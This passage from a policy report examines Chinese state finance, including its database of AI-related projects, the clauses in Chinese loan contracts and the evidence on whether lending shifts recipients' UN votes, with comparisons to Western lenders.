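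The terms have also become more commercial. Aid made up 22 per cent of Chinese loans and grants in 2000 and 1 per cent in 2023. AidData applies the OECD aid rule in force each year, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But the average grant element of China's loans also fell, from 7.4 to 1.4 per cent, which suggests most of the change is real.

### Chinese and Western totals

Because AidData applies the OECD's categories, it is possible to compare China with Western donors. Parks and colleagues give these figures:

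| Type of finance | China | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Aid and other official flows to developing countries, 2000–2023 | $1.38 trillion | All DAC donors: $3.87 trillion, of which the United States: $1 trillion |
| Aid and other official flows to developing countries, 2023 | $87 billion | United States: $61 billion |
| All loans and grants, to countries of any income, 2023 | $141 billion | World Bank: $92 billion |

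The $1.38 trillion is higher than the $1.22 trillion in AidData's separate developing-country dataset, probably because the larger figure includes short-term emergency loans that lenders repeatedly renewed.

China is the largest single government lender to developing countries, but Western donors together have provided nearly three times as much since 2000. Between 2014 and 2023, China committed about 1.5 times as much as the United States and about twice as much as Germany. Wooley quotes a stronger claim, that China outspent the United States by more than two to one in 2023. That ratio appears to compare China's $141 billion, which includes loans to rich countries, with an American figure of $61 billion that excludes them. On a like-for-like basis, the ratio was about 1.4 to one.

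A similar problem affects the finding that China's flows equalled 40 per cent of those from OECD countries in 2023, up from 5 per cent at the start of the century. Parks and colleagues warn that the 40 per cent figure may be too high, because it includes Chinese money for rich countries, while OECD members do not report theirs. If it was calculated from the $141 billion total, China's flows to developing countries would equal about 25 per cent of OECD members' flows to them.

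China's aid is small by comparison. It averaged $5.7 billion a year between 2000 and 2023, roughly as much as Italy's, and fell to $1.9 billion in 2023. This difference matters for AI capacity building because training and policy advice are usually free to the recipient, which makes them more like aid than loans. Western donors started with a large lead in this kind of help, but the closure of USAID in 2025, after the period the table covers, has probably reduced it.

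Researchers can't test Steinwand's theory of competing funders with global totals, because the theory depends on the balance of money in each country. AidData's developing-country dataset is more useful, since researchers can compare it with the OECD's records by country and year.

### The database of Chinese AI projects

AidData and RAND, an American research organisation, have built a database of AI projects that received Chinese state finance. Bouey, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *China's AI Exports Database (CAIED)*, list 155 projects worth $4.5 billion between 2000 and 2017. They used data-mining tools to pick these out of version 2.0 of AidData's dataset, which held 13,427 projects worth $843 billion. The AI projects therefore made up about 1.2 per cent of the projects and 0.5 per cent of the money:

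$4.5 billion ÷ $843 billion ≈ 0.0053

The average AI project cost about $29 million, less than half the average of $63 million for the whole dataset. The AI projects' true share of the money may be slightly lower than 0.5 per cent, because Huawei or the Chinese military paid for some of them, and the $843 billion may not include those projects.

Even this small share exaggerates how much AI China was exporting, because the database counts "AI infrastructure" as well as "AI applications". An AI application is a project that uses AI, such as facial recognition or software that helps doctors diagnose disease. AI infrastructure is either critical infrastructure for such applications or a tool that would allow a country to add AI in the future. This includes data centres and fibre-optic cables, and could include almost any modern digital equipment.

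The definitions are broad enough to include projects that may not use AI. Cambodia's entries are a grant of 20 million yuan in 2014 for a police network of closed-circuit television (CCTV) cameras and a donation of 200 ultrasound machines in 2015. Those for Laos include a loan of 280 million yuan from China Exim in 2007 to put government services online, and a cloud computing laboratory that Huawei gave to the national university in 2012. Cameras can supply images to train a facial recognition system, and a government with digital records can later analyse them with AI. But few governments made much use of AI when the Lao loan was made, and a camera network monitored only by police officers contains no AI.

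This breadth is partly an advantage for studying dependence, because switching costs should be highest for networks, data centres and government records. The database is therefore a reasonable list of early Chinese projects that might have created lock-in. It is not a good measure of how much AI developing countries have received, or a sound basis for conclusions about models or chatbots.

Its country count is also unreliable. Solomon (2023), in *AidData and RAND release new dataset, report on China's AI exports*, gives 51 countries. Bouey and colleagues give 65 on the database's own page, which has the same date, and some academic work that uses the data gives 64. All of these sources give 155 projects, so the project count is safer to quote. Neither AidData page explains the difference in country counts. The 65 may include countries where the Chinese military was the only funder, since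 that page mentions military funding in its count and Solomon's does not. The two pages may also treat projects spanning several countries differently.

The growth rates also need care. The database has 155 projects over 18 years, fewer than nine a year on average, so a handful of projects or a different choice of years can change the rate substantially. Solomon reports that AI exports rose fivefold between 2005 and 2011 and doubled again between 2012 and 2017. *School of Health's Jennifer Bouey, PhD, Leads Database Project* (2023), an announcement by the lead researcher's school at Georgetown University, gives a three- to fourfold rise between 2005 and 2012. The change in what China financed is more informative. Cables and data centres drove the early growth, and applications such as facial recognition became more important later. This fits the idea of a supplier selling applications to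 run on infrastructure it has already sold, but it would fit equally well if AI applications had become good enough to sell.

Solomon also reports that most recipients of China's AI projects were not liberal democracies and that most lacked strong data protection laws in 2017. But developing countries in general often lacked such laws, and a much larger share of China's AI projects than of its other projects went to countries that had them.

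### What the records leave out

Commercial sales are probably the largest omission. Researchers who study the facial recognition trade counted 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones (Taipei Times, 2024). China made 238 of them and the United States 211. China's deals in this one technology outnumber all the projects in the AI database, although the periods differ and some deals may appear in both. No comparable list of state-financed projects includes American AI exports, so a reader who relied on the database alone might think China was the only supplier.

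Records of Chinese state finance could also miss most of the data centre projects in which Chinese companies take part. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviews 775 data centre projects outside the United States. Chinese companies had a role in 12 per cent of them, and Chinese government bodies in just over 1 per cent. The records might still catch some projects where a state bank had lent to the company without any visible role in the project. By value, Chinese companies were involved in only 0.3 per cent of the projects meant for AI, so even a perfect record of Chinese lending would cover very little of the market for AI computing power.

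Lending databases don't record a ministry's download of a free open-weight model or its cheap access to a company's model over the internet, because neither involves a loan or grant. Training sometimes appears, because AidData counts scholarships and technical assistance as grants, but it makes up very little of the total. The dataset has about 12,900 grant-financed projects and 19,400 loan-financed ones, yet grants account for only 2.5 per cent of the money. A two-week course that persuades a regulator to copy another country's AI rules might matter more than a $50 million cable, but its recorded value would be tiny by comparison.

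The records also stop too early to test for lock-in. A loan record shows what a system cost to build and sometimes who built it, but the test in the previous section needs the incumbent's yearly price, the rival's price and the cost of switching. These arise after construction, in maintenance contracts, software licences and later upgrades, which ministries usually pay for from their own budgets. Loan contracts can contain further clues about the lender's power, but researchers can read only those that have become public.

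After the 2007 loan for the first phase of the e-government project in Laos, the two governments signed a framework agreement in 2008 for a second phase worth 546 million yuan, nearly twice as much. If the same supplier won that work without competition, this could be an early sign of lock-in, or the Lao government may simply have been satisfied. We can't tell from the AI database which explanation is right, or even whether the two sides ever signed a loan agreement for the second phase.

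The AI database ends in 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release. In 2023 Bouey and colleagues were working on extending it to 2021, so it would still end before then. AidData's main dataset covers commitments through 2023, the year before China held its first AI capacity-building workshop.

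## What loan contracts require of borrowers

Chinese state lenders have signed more than 2,000 loan agreements with developing countries since the early 2000s, and neither side normally publishes them. *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2022) examines 100 agreements that had become public. These contracts are the best evidence of what the lenders are entitled to do after signing, but they are much weaker evidence of what the lenders do.

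### How the researchers found and compared the contracts

AidData's staff searched borrowing countries' debt records, official gazettes and parliamentary websites, and their sample includes every Chinese loan contract they had found by December 2020. The 100 contracts come from 24 countries and are worth $36.6 billion, roughly 5 per cent of estimated Chinese lending. China Exim was the lender in 76 of them and China Development Bank in eight. Thirteen of the 100 financed communications projects.

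The sample is not random, and a government willing to publish its contracts may also bargain harder than one that hides them. But each lender used nearly the same form with every borrower, whatever the region or income level, so the 76 China Exim contracts are probably a good guide to that bank's other loans. The eight China Development Bank contracts are a weaker basis for conclusions about that lender.

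For comparison, the researchers used 142 contracts between Cameroon and 28 other lenders. Nearly three-quarters of them came from multilateral lenders such as the World Bank and the African Development Bank. Cameroon was the only developing country that had published all its project loan contracts. Two teams, at Georgetown University and the Kiel Institute in Germany, independently read both sets and recorded about 100 features of each contract. Cameroon may be an unusual borrower, but the main differences remained when the researchers compared only loans to Cameroon. That check could not include China Development Bank, because the sample has none of its loans to Cameroon.

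The table gives the share of each group's contracts that contain each of four kinds of clause. Some groups are small (eight contracts for China Development Bank, 12 for commercial banks and 17 for OECD governments), so one contract can change a percentage a lot.

| Clause | China Exim | China Development Bank | OECD governments' lenders | Multilateral lenders | Commercial banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
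| Special account or other security | 22% | 75% | 7% | 1% | 8% |
| Exclusion from collective debt relief | 81% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cross-default | 100% | 100% | 62% | 11% | 100% |
| Compensation for changes in law | 15% | 100% | 62% | 0% | 100% |

### Secrecy and lender-controlled accounts

Every China Exim contract in the sample since 2014 obliges the borrower to keep the terms secret unless the law requires disclosure. Before 2014, only one in 37 did. China Development Bank uses separate secrecy letters. The only public letter covers both sides and expires six months after signing. Lenders in the comparison group often have secrecy clauses too, but these mostly protect the borrower's information or the lender's own documents. Only two of these clauses, both from the French development agency, bind the borrower as broadly as China Exim's.

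When loan terms are secret, a parliament can't debate them, and a ministry negotiating its next loan can't compare prices with neighbouring countries. Other lenders may also charge more if they can't tell how much the government owes. Under the exception for disclosure required by law, a country that passes a law requiring publication should be able to publish its loan terms without breaking the contract.

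About 30 per cent of the Chinese contracts, covering 55 per cent of the money lent, require the borrower to keep a special bank account, usually at a bank the lender accepts. The borrower pays income into it, and the lender can take what it is owed from the balance. Only three of the 142 comparison contracts have anything similar. Under a $1 billion loan from China Development Bank to Ecuador in 2010, Ecuador's state oil company had to sell PetroChina at least 15,000 barrels of crude a day. PetroChina deposited its payments in an account at the bank in China, and the bank could also use the balance to cover Ecuador's other debts to it.

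*How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025), a later study covering far more loans, identifies 620 secured loans to public borrowers in 57 developing countries between 2000 and 2021. These were worth $418 billion, or 46 per cent of all Chinese lending to such borrowers. The true share may be higher, because the study counts a loan as secured only if documents support it. China Development Bank secured 68 per cent of its lending and China Exim 23 per cent. This is close to the pattern in the 100 contracts, which suggests that the smaller sample is not badly skewed.

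The collateral is mostly cash. Land and buildings back only 5 per cent of the secured lending, so few of these loans fit the popular account that China lends for ports in order to seize them. About 62 per cent of the secured lending relies on income or assets unrelated to the project, typically the country's main export. In 14 mostly poor commodity exporters, the balances in the accounts holding this cash averaged more than 20 per cent of a year's payments on foreign public debt. The government can't spend that money on schools or on equipment from a rival supplier, and a newly elected government inherits the arrangement. Nearly half of the secured lending shares its collateral with other loans, so the restriction can last until the borrower has repaid all of them.

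### Debt relief, default and changes in law

When a government can't pay its debts, it often turns to the Paris Club, a group of mostly Western creditor governments that agree on relief together. The club requires the debtor to seek comparable relief from its other creditors. In 74 per cent of the Chinese contracts, the borrower promises not to seek such relief. The government must then break one commitment or the other, and if it keeps the Chinese one, it has to bargain with each Chinese bank separately when it badly needs their goodwill.

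All the commercial banks in the comparison group use cross-default clauses, which let a lender demand full repayment of its own loan if the borrower defaults on a debt to another lender. Three of seven China Development Bank contracts also cover the treatment of Chinese companies. Under the 2010 Ecuador contract, the borrower defaults if any public body takes action that disadvantages a Chinese company, unless the action has general effect across the country. A ban aimed at one Chinese telecoms supplier could therefore entitle the bank to recall a loan unrelated to telecoms. None of the comparison contracts has a similar term.

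More than 90 per cent of the Chinese contracts allow the lender to cancel the loan and demand immediate repayment after certain changes in law or policy in the lender's or the borrower's country. China Exim's usual clause applies only if the change makes it impossible for one side to perform the contract. But four of its five ordinary-rate export loans also let the bank cancel if the loan conflicts with a "directive of any agency". Commercial banks use clauses like this to protect themselves from new regulations or sanctions, but a state bank's own government may write the directive.

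Under the loans that China Development Bank made on its own, a break in diplomatic relations with China is also a default. A borrower that switched recognition from Beijing to Taipei would risk having to repay at once. Two contracts with India's export-import bank contain a similar term.

About 30 per cent of the Chinese contracts make the borrower pay the lender's extra costs when the law changes. A government can still pass a stricter environmental or labour law, but doing so may cost it money. Western lenders use this clause too, and OECD governments' lenders use it more often than China Exim does. The strictest version in the sample, in a 2008 mining and infrastructure agreement with the Democratic Republic of Congo, exempts the Chinese contractor from any new law that would harm it.

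### Argentina's railway and dams

In 2016 a new Argentine government wanted to cancel two hydroelectric dams on the Santa Cruz River in Patagonia on environmental grounds. China Development Bank and two other Chinese state banks had agreed to lend $4.7 billion for them. China Development Bank had a separate $2 billion loan for the Belgrano Cargas railway, and that contract allowed the bank to cancel the railway loan if Argentina defaulted on the dam loan or cancelled it. The bank wrote to the government in March, citing the clause and threatening to cancel the railway loan. According to Gelpern and colleagues, the government quickly reversed course.

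In deciding whether to abandon the dams, Argentina had to weigh their electricity, the environmental damage and the cost of breaking the building contract. Because of the clause, it would also have had to find new money for the railway, which raised the finance at stake from $4.7 billion to $6.7 billion. Abandoning the dams would have cost less than that, since a government that loses a loan no longer has to repay it, but Argentina would have had to borrow elsewhere on whatever terms it could get.

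This is stronger evidence of policy dependence than a borrower voting with its lender, because the government wanted something else before the threat. But it is one case, and the study doesn't examine the government's other possible reasons for reversing, such as compensation claims from the builders or hopes of further Chinese loans. The threat also depended on the bank having money left to withhold. Once the bank had paid out the railway loan in full, it could only have demanded early repayment.

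### How often lenders have used the clauses

Gelpern and colleagues did not systematically study enforcement, and they warn that courts in a major financial centre would probably not enforce several of the unusual terms, including the promise to avoid collective debt relief. Most of the contracts specify Chinese law and arbitration in China, where the outcome is harder to predict. Some clauses may be there mainly to deter borrowers or to reassure the lender's own officials.

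The study describes two occasions on which a Chinese lender invoked these terms. Both involved China Development Bank, and the study reports no court case in either. One was the letter to Argentina, and the other came after journalists released a video revealing the terms of an oil-backed loan to Ecuador. The bank's representative complained to the finance ministry, asked for an investigation into the leak and hinted that future lending might depend on the response.

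Lenders also pass up chances to enforce their contracts. Russia lent to Ukraine in 2013 on terms that seem to have allowed it to demand repayment over Ukraine's unpaid gas bills. It did not, and sued only after Ukraine stopped paying the loan itself. When Ecuador could not pay its debts in 2020, China Development Bank let it postpone a year's payments, according to the Center for Global Development, an American think tank. Bondholders took a 9 per cent cut that year. The bank set the terms of its relief itself, as the clauses against collective relief are meant to ensure.

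Two known letters in 20 years could mean that threats are rare, that they usually stay private, or that borrowers avoid provoking them, as Hirschman would expect. The special accounts protect the lender without any threat, because money arrives in them throughout the life of the loan. This protection, the most important one, covers nearly half of China's lending to public borrowers.

### Policy conditions in Western contracts

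The comparison in *How China Lends* makes Western lenders look less demanding than they are, because its checklist is based on a standard commercial loan contract and Cameroon's database covers project loans. Conditions about spending, privatisation and trade usually come with loans that support a government's budget. The study does not report how many lenders set such conditions.

Under the World Bank's *Financing Agreement for Loan 9114 EC*, a loan to Ecuador takes effect only if the Bank is satisfied with the government's progress on an agreed programme and with the "adequacy of the Borrower's macroeconomic policy framework". The Bank decides what is adequate, so it has about as much discretion as China Exim has under its cancellation clause. But anyone can read the Bank's condition, and the government knows before the money arrives which policies the Bank will examine.

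Multilateral lenders have also stopped payments because they disliked a borrower's policies. The World Bank helped finance an oil pipeline from Chad through Cameroon on condition that Chad's oil revenue passed through an account in London, with a public board approving withdrawals. When Chad changed its law in 2006, the Bank suspended most of its payments and froze the account. The two sides settled later that year, and Chad recovered part of the money. A later review concluded that the arrangement had been fragile and ineffective as a policy tool. The World Bank used the same method as China Development Bank, but its purpose was to control how Chad spent the money.

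### The American agreement with Ecuador

In January 2021, in the last days of Donald Trump's first term, the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a government agency that finances private investment abroad, signed a framework agreement with Ecuador. DFC's chief executive, Adam Boehler, presented the agreement as a way to refinance "predatory Chinese debt". DFC offered up to $2.8 billion, according to BNamericas' *DFC and Ecuador Sign Framework Agreement to Support Development, Private Sector Investment*. Other reports give $3.5 billion, probably because they include the $700 million that Ecuador's finance ministry expected from commercial banks. According to Primicias' *Ecuador firma acuerdo con DFC para crédito por USD 3.500 millones*, the ministry described an eight-year loan at 2.48 per cent interest, with payment depending on Ecuador raising money from state assets.

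The *Financial Times* reported that in return Ecuador would keep Chinese companies out of its telecoms networks. The Ecuadorian newspaper *Expreso*, citing that report, said one of the main conditions was that Ecuador join the "Clean Network", an American campaign against Chinese telecoms suppliers. Huawei was already testing 5G equipment in Ecuador. Saldinger (2021) also reports the exclusion in *US DFC looks to balance foreign policy and development mandates*, after interviewing Boehler. The Center for Global Development pointed out that the agreement was unpublished, so the exact wording of the promise is uncertain.

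The agreement was also much weaker than the headlines suggested. Saldinger describes it as a non-binding framework with no specific loans, and DFC had to approve each project separately. An opinion article on CuencaHighLife, a news site in Ecuador, quotes a provision that let the two sides change the terms by written agreement. Jorge Heine, a former Chilean ambassador to China, objected that Ecuador would give up some of the most advanced and cost-effective equipment on the market, according to Boston University's *Heine Comments on DFC-Ecuador Lending Agreement*. The Center for Global Development said the money would help Chinese lenders recover their loans early and in full, while bondholders had just accepted losses.

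By March 2021 DFC's new leadership was reviewing the agreement along with the agency's other non-binding commitments. In December 2022 Rubio (2022), then a US senator, reminded DFC that the previous administration had "promised" up to $2.8 billion and urged it to give Ecuador alternatives to Chinese-backed investment in telecoms and other sectors. His letter suggests that DFC had paid out little or nothing under the framework, and that Ecuador still had reason to consider Chinese suppliers. If so, the agreement shows what the United States wanted to buy, but not that it succeeded in buying it.

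Ecuador might also have found it hard to satisfy both lenders. If the clause protecting Chinese companies was still in force in 2021, a telecoms ban aimed at Chinese suppliers could have counted as a default on China Development Bank's loan. The two lenders would then have been asking for incompatible policies, as in Steinwand's theory of competing funders. That doesn't necessarily make a government freer, because it may face a penalty whichever lender it sides with.

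The United States has since sought similar commitments through trade. In the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Republic of Ecuador*, a trade deal signed in March 2026, Ecuador agrees to cooperate on export controls and to review foreign investment for security risks. The main text names no Chinese company. In return, Ecuador gets lower tariffs, and the United States will "consider" financing from DFC and its export-import bank. The United States may withdraw if Ecuador signs a new trade deal that undermines the agreement, and either side can leave on 30 days' notice.

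### Which clauses could appear in AI contracts

A loan for a data centre could contain every clause described above, because it is an infrastructure loan. A contract for cloud services or access to a model may create no debt to recall or collect, in which case a promise about debt relief would have little purpose. The supplier also has less need of a special account if it can stop the service when a customer doesn't pay.

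AI contracts could easily include the secrecy clauses found in loan contracts. If a ministry can't reveal what it pays for a cloud service, other governments can't test the lock-in theory by checking whether the supplier charges locked-in customers more than new ones. AI contracts could also require customers to compensate suppliers for changes in law, such as the cost of complying with a new data protection or AI safety rule, and a finance ministry might then oppose the rule.

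Cancellation could matter more to a cloud customer than to a borrower, because the customer would lose the service, while the borrower would have to repay early but keep its railway. A supplier will want the right to stop service if its own government forbids the sale, for example through export controls. A ministry running a downloaded open-weight model on its own computers is much less exposed to cancellation, although licence terms may still limit how it uses the model.

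Cross-default could link services that a government could otherwise replace one at a time. The invented ministry would spend 12 million dollars to leave its cloud supplier and has five years left. Suppose leaving also allowed a state bank to recall a 20 million dollar loan for the phone network, and a replacement loan cost three percentage points more in interest. If the ministry repaid the new loan all at once at the end, it would pay an extra 0.6 million a year, or 3 million over five years. The cost of leaving would rise to 15 million, and the cloud supplier could charge 3 million a year more than its rivals instead of 2.4 million. If nobody would refinance the loan, the ministry might not be able to leave at all.

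The reported term in the Ecuador framework is probably the easiest to copy, because a provider of subsidised chips or computing power could require the recipient to exclude a rival's equipment without making a loan. Published contracts would show whether such terms are common and whether customers have the right to inspect a system or take their data elsewhere. To show that a clause changed a government's policy, researchers would need a sequence like Argentina's, where a decision was followed by a letter citing the clause and, soon afterwards, a reversal. Secrecy clauses make such letters hard to find, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence that threats are rare.

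## Whether finance moves votes at the United Nations

Lenders' letters to finance ministries usually stay private, but the United Nations General Assembly publicly records dozens of votes a year, so researchers can check whether governments that take China's money begin to vote as China does. There is stronger evidence that China gives more to governments that already vote with it than that its money changes how they vote.

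### How votes become a score

The simplest alignment score is the share of votes on which two countries agree. Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues (2016), in *Apples and Dragon Fruits*, use a version that runs from 0 (never agree) to 1 (always agree) and counts an abstention or absence as half an agreement. Suppose that in a year with ten votes a country sides with China seven times, abstains twice when China votes yes, and opposes China once. Its score is

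(7 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.8

This score can change even if no government changes its mind, because the Assembly votes on different things each year. *Chinese official lending, infrastructure development and bilateral political alignment* (Durif, Monnier and Di Meglio, 2024) covers 1,630 votes from 2000 to 2020. African countries' average score with China was 0.76 on resolutions about the Middle East, human rights, colonialism and economics, but 0.64 on nuclear weapons and disarmament. If nuclear weapons and disarmament rose from 40 to 60 per cent of the votes and the other topics made up the rest, the average would fall from about 0.71 to 0.69.

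Many researchers therefore prefer *ideal points*. A statistical model places every country on a line according to its votes and estimates where on that line each resolution divides the membership. A yes vote on a resolution that almost everyone supports then provides little information about the country that casts it. In the version Steinwand uses, China's ideal point in 2020 was −1.65 and that of the United States was 2.71. He points out that an ideal point describes how a government behaves, which may differ from what it wants if another country is pressuring it.

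Both methods also treat votes that China cares about the same as votes it ignores. The US State Department reports to Congress each year on the votes it considers important. Dreher and colleagues had no Chinese equivalent, so they checked their results on the American list, reasoning that votes that matter to the United States probably matter to China too.

### Who receives the money

A borrower may have agreed with China long before its first loan, so researchers need to know how China chooses its recipients.

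Dreher and colleagues examined AidData's records of Chinese finance for 50 African countries from 2000 to 2012. They compared what each country received in a year with its votes, trade, debts and institutions the year before. A country whose voting score was 0.1 higher received 51 per cent more in grants. Durif's total averages about 78 votes a year, so 0.1 is roughly eight votes. China's aid also depended on the recipient's position on Taiwan. Chad received nothing from 2000 to 2005 and got its first Chinese money after it restored relations with Beijing in August 2006.

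Commerce explained Chinese loans and other official flows (OOF) better than voting scores, which made no clear difference to either. A country that traded 1 per cent more with China received 0.7 per cent more OOF. Oil producers received about 37 times as much as other countries, although the sample is too small for the exact multiple to mean much. Countries with heavier debts received less, which is the opposite of what a lender setting debt traps would do. Grants were about a tenth of the total and loans were 86 per cent, so most of the money did not follow votes.

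This study uses no instrumental variable. It looks at votes from the year before each grant, so the grant cannot have caused the votes it is supposed to reward. However, decades of friendship between two governments would produce the same pattern without any payment for votes.

Other estimates differ a lot. William & Mary's *Who's the big boss of the global south* cites an AidData estimate that a government can expect 276 per cent more finance if it raises its share of votes with China by ten percentage points. That is more than five times the African figure for a similar change in votes, which shows how much these results depend on the countries and the type of finance. *Debunking Myths about China* (Van Grieken and Kantorowicz, 2019) applied the African study's approach to the Pacific islands from 2000 to 2014 and found no reward for votes. Yet China's ambassador to Vanuatu had said that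 Beijing required support at the UN in return for aid, because "there is no free lunch". The Pacific has few countries, so the study could easily have missed a modest reward.

Rotating positions allow a cleaner test. The chair of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) rotates alphabetically among its members, and the chair of the African Union rotates among the continent's five regions. Because these rotations do not depend on China, a country's friendship with China cannot easily explain a jump in Chinese money during its year as chair. Between 2000 and 2017, countries received about ten times as much from Chinese government agencies in the years they held the chair as in other years, while lending by China's policy banks and commercial banks did not rise.

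In July 2012 Cambodia, then chair of ASEAN, blocked a joint statement because it criticised China's conduct in the South China Sea. Two months later China pledged more than 500 million dollars in loans and grants to Cambodia and thanked it for its part as chair. Because the pledge came afterwards, it may have rewarded Cambodia for a choice it would have made anyway.

China's foreign ministry issued the country's AI capacity-building plan, so the free courses it promises are more likely than a bank loan for a data centre to be allocated for political reasons.

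### Using steel to separate money from friendship

Economists have the same problem when they ask whether aid makes countries grow, because donors may prefer countries that are already growing. Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, in *Aid, China, and Growth*, dealt with it by finding a reason for Chinese finance to rise and fall that has nothing to do with the recipient. They studied 138 countries from 2000 to 2014. Their method is an instrumental variable, and it combines two pieces of information:

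1. How much steel China produced each year. When its mills make more than the country can use, Beijing has more reason to pay for construction abroad.
2. How often each country received Chinese aid over the period. A surplus of steel should bring more money to a regular recipient than to one that rarely receives any.

The product of the two predicts how much Chinese finance each country receives each year. The researchers use only the part of the finance that this prediction explains.

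The same design could measure the effect of finance on votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A received Chinese finance in 90 per cent of years and country B in 10 per cent. In a year when steel output is high, A receives an extra 90 million dollars and B an extra 10 million. A's voting score rises by 0.020 and B's by 0.004. A has received 80 million more than B, and its score has risen by 0.016 more, so the estimated effect is

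0.016 ÷ 0.8 = 0.02 for every 100 million dollars

The method uses only changes in votes, so the answer is the same even if A has been China's friend for decades. A war that shifted every country's votes would not affect the answer either, because it would shift A's and B's votes alike.

The answer is right only if a steel boom changes A's votes relative to B's through finance alone. If A sells iron ore, a boom in Chinese steel brings it more trade as well as more loans, and the trade might change its votes. Devpolicy Blog's *Chinese (and Western) aid boosts short-run economic growth* (2022) describes a second instrument in the same study, which replaces steel with China's foreign currency reserves. Similar results from both instruments would be reassuring, but a long Chinese boom could raise steel output and reserves at once. The method also measures only the effect of money that rises and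 falls with China's capacity to lend, so it may capture the effect of funding a bridge but has little bearing on a two-week course on AI rules.

### Whether Chinese money changes votes

In *Hidden Strings Attached*, Raess, Ren and Wagner (2022) studied the commercial lending that makes up most Chinese finance. They found that recipients' votes in the General Assembly moved closer to China's, but only if the recipients were democracies. According to Durif and colleagues, an earlier version of the research found that recipients' votes also moved away from those of the United States.

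The theory of aid as payment for policy predicts the reverse, because dictators should sell their votes for less than elected presidents. Autocracies may already have voted with China so often that they could hardly vote with it more. Research on American aid, summarised by Steinwand, suggests another possible explanation. Carter and Stone argued in 2015 that democratic recipients support American positions more because Washington's threats to withhold aid are more credible against democracies. It is not obvious why Beijing's threats would also be more credible against democracies.

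Durif and colleagues reached a different result for Africa. They matched Chinese loans to 47 governments with those countries' voting scores from 2000 to 2020 (903 observations). A simple comparison showed no clear link. When they used an instrumental variable, an extra $160 million of loans in a year lowered a country's score by about 0.01, equivalent to less than one changed vote out of 78 a year.

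Even this small effect is doubtful. The result is statistically significant only when the authors average each year's score with the scores for the years before and after, which counts votes cast before a loan as part of its effect. Their instrument is the country's debt to China as a share of its economy, and they argue that this debt can affect votes only through loans. But the debt consists of past loans, which past friendship with China may explain. They also suggest that heavy debts turned governments against China. If so, debt affects votes directly, and the instrument is invalid.

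As a check, the authors put the debt ratio straight into the model in place of loans and obtained an effect of −0.0020. This adds no independent evidence, because it is just the product of the two steps of the original calculation:

0.0389 × (−0.0513) ≈ −0.0020

Their model also does not control for each year separately, so it cannot fully separate the effect of lending from the changes in the UN agenda that they document. Among the ten largest borrowers, the link between debt and votes was positive. Their data are stronger evidence that Chinese loans won few African votes than that the loans lost any.

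Currency swap agreements with China, a different kind of finance, give a government credit that it can draw on in a crisis. *China's bilateral swap agreements and foreign policy* (2026) compares each participating country with a stand-in built from other countries whose foreign policy had followed a similar path before the agreement. On average, participating countries moved towards China in the short run. Financially vulnerable countries and supporters of China's global leadership accounted for this shift, and also for an effect in the medium run. Because a country may need the credit later, its government has reason to stay on good terms with China even before drawing any money. That fits the idea that expected money buys more influence than money already spent. But governments may sign swap agreements just as they are turning towards China for other reasons, which a stand-in based on past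 foreign policy would miss.

National Intelligence University (2021), which trains American intelligence officers, found that support for China's positions in the UN General Assembly fell between 2005 and 2018, while Chinese companies' investment abroad grew enormously. The trend is stronger evidence against a large effect of investment on votes than against a small one, because support might have fallen further without the investment.

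### Western money and the American response

The research on Western funders is older and also links money to votes. Steinwand's review of it mentions three results. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008) found that countries receiving American aid paid directly into the government's budget voted more with the United States, but found nothing comparable for other Western donors. Dreher and Sturm (2012) found that countries with International Monetary Fund adjustment programmes, or World Bank loans on ordinary terms, voted more like Western countries on average. The third result is Carter and Stone's finding about democracies. These links make it hard to argue that buying votes is peculiar to China.

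Western donors also reward friendly countries. Earlier research cited by Dreher and colleagues found that a developing country that wins a two-year seat on the UN Security Council receives much more Western aid during those two years. Kamanga (2025), in *Diplomatic Leverage and Political Signaling*, studied 93 developing countries between 2000 and 2016 and found that those that voted more with the United States received more aid from Western donors as a group the following year. But voting with Washington on the issues it calls important brought almost no reward, although a donor buying votes would pay most for those. Kamanga reads general agreement as a signal of partnership to Western donors as a whole. Alternatively, countries that share Western views may attract aid for other reasons.

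American aid also responds to Chinese finance. *Contesting Influence* (Caiazzo, Panizza and Zazzaro, 2026) found that when China commits 1 per cent more to a country, the United States commits about 0.33 per cent more. Suppose a country receives 100 million dollars from China and 60 million from the United States. If China commits 10 million more, the United States should commit about 2 million more.

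The researchers adapted the steel instrument. They measured how far China's output of steel, iron, aluminium, cement and glass was above or below its trend, and multiplied this by the share of years in which each country did not recognise Taiwan, since countries that recognise Taiwan receive much less from China. The link between Chinese and American aid disappeared in a plain comparison that allowed for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them, and became clear only with the instrument.

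The estimate therefore depends on whether the instrument is valid. World commodity prices could influence American aid directly, but the result barely changed when the paper removed the part of China's output that those prices and world industrial production could explain. A more serious limit is that the estimate draws heavily on countries where recognition of Taiwan was changing or in dispute. Fifteen countries switched recognition between 2000 and 2019, 14 of them from Taiwan to Beijing. The United States may react more strongly in such countries than elsewhere, and the paper presents its result as an effect for them, not as an average for all recipients.

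The response was stronger in countries that buy more American exports, host a larger share of the American troops in their region, or vote more with the United States. This suggests Washington uses aid mainly to keep its existing friends. The authors acknowledge that a disaster or war could attract money from both countries without any rivalry.

If American aid rises whenever Chinese finance does, the studies of Chinese loans and votes measure the combined effect of both. The two could pull a government in opposite directions and leave its votes almost unchanged, even if each had considerable influence. An instrument for Chinese finance cannot solve this problem, because the extra American aid is a result of the Chinese finance. The finding is also encouraging for recipients, because in theory funders might avoid countries where a rival is already paying, but the United States seems to do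 the opposite.

### What happens to votes when a borrower cannot pay

While a loan is going well, it is hard to tell where the lender's influence comes from, because the borrower has the project, the debt and the hope of more money all at once. Default separates these, because the borrower keeps the project and still owes the debt but can no longer count on new money from the same lender. Steinwand's study of votes during debt crises covers 26 low-income countries from 1990 to 2020, including Zambia but not Sri Lanka, whose income was slightly too high.

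For each country and year he uses three main measures. The country's position is its ideal point. Arrears are the value of payments on government debt that it has failed to make to any creditor, in units of 100 million dollars. *Tilt* measures how far its debts lean towards China. If s is China's share of everything the country owes to China and to the main Western and multilateral lenders, then

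tilt = 1 − 2 × √(s × (1 − s))

when s is more than a half, and zero otherwise. Tilt is 1 if China holds all of this debt.

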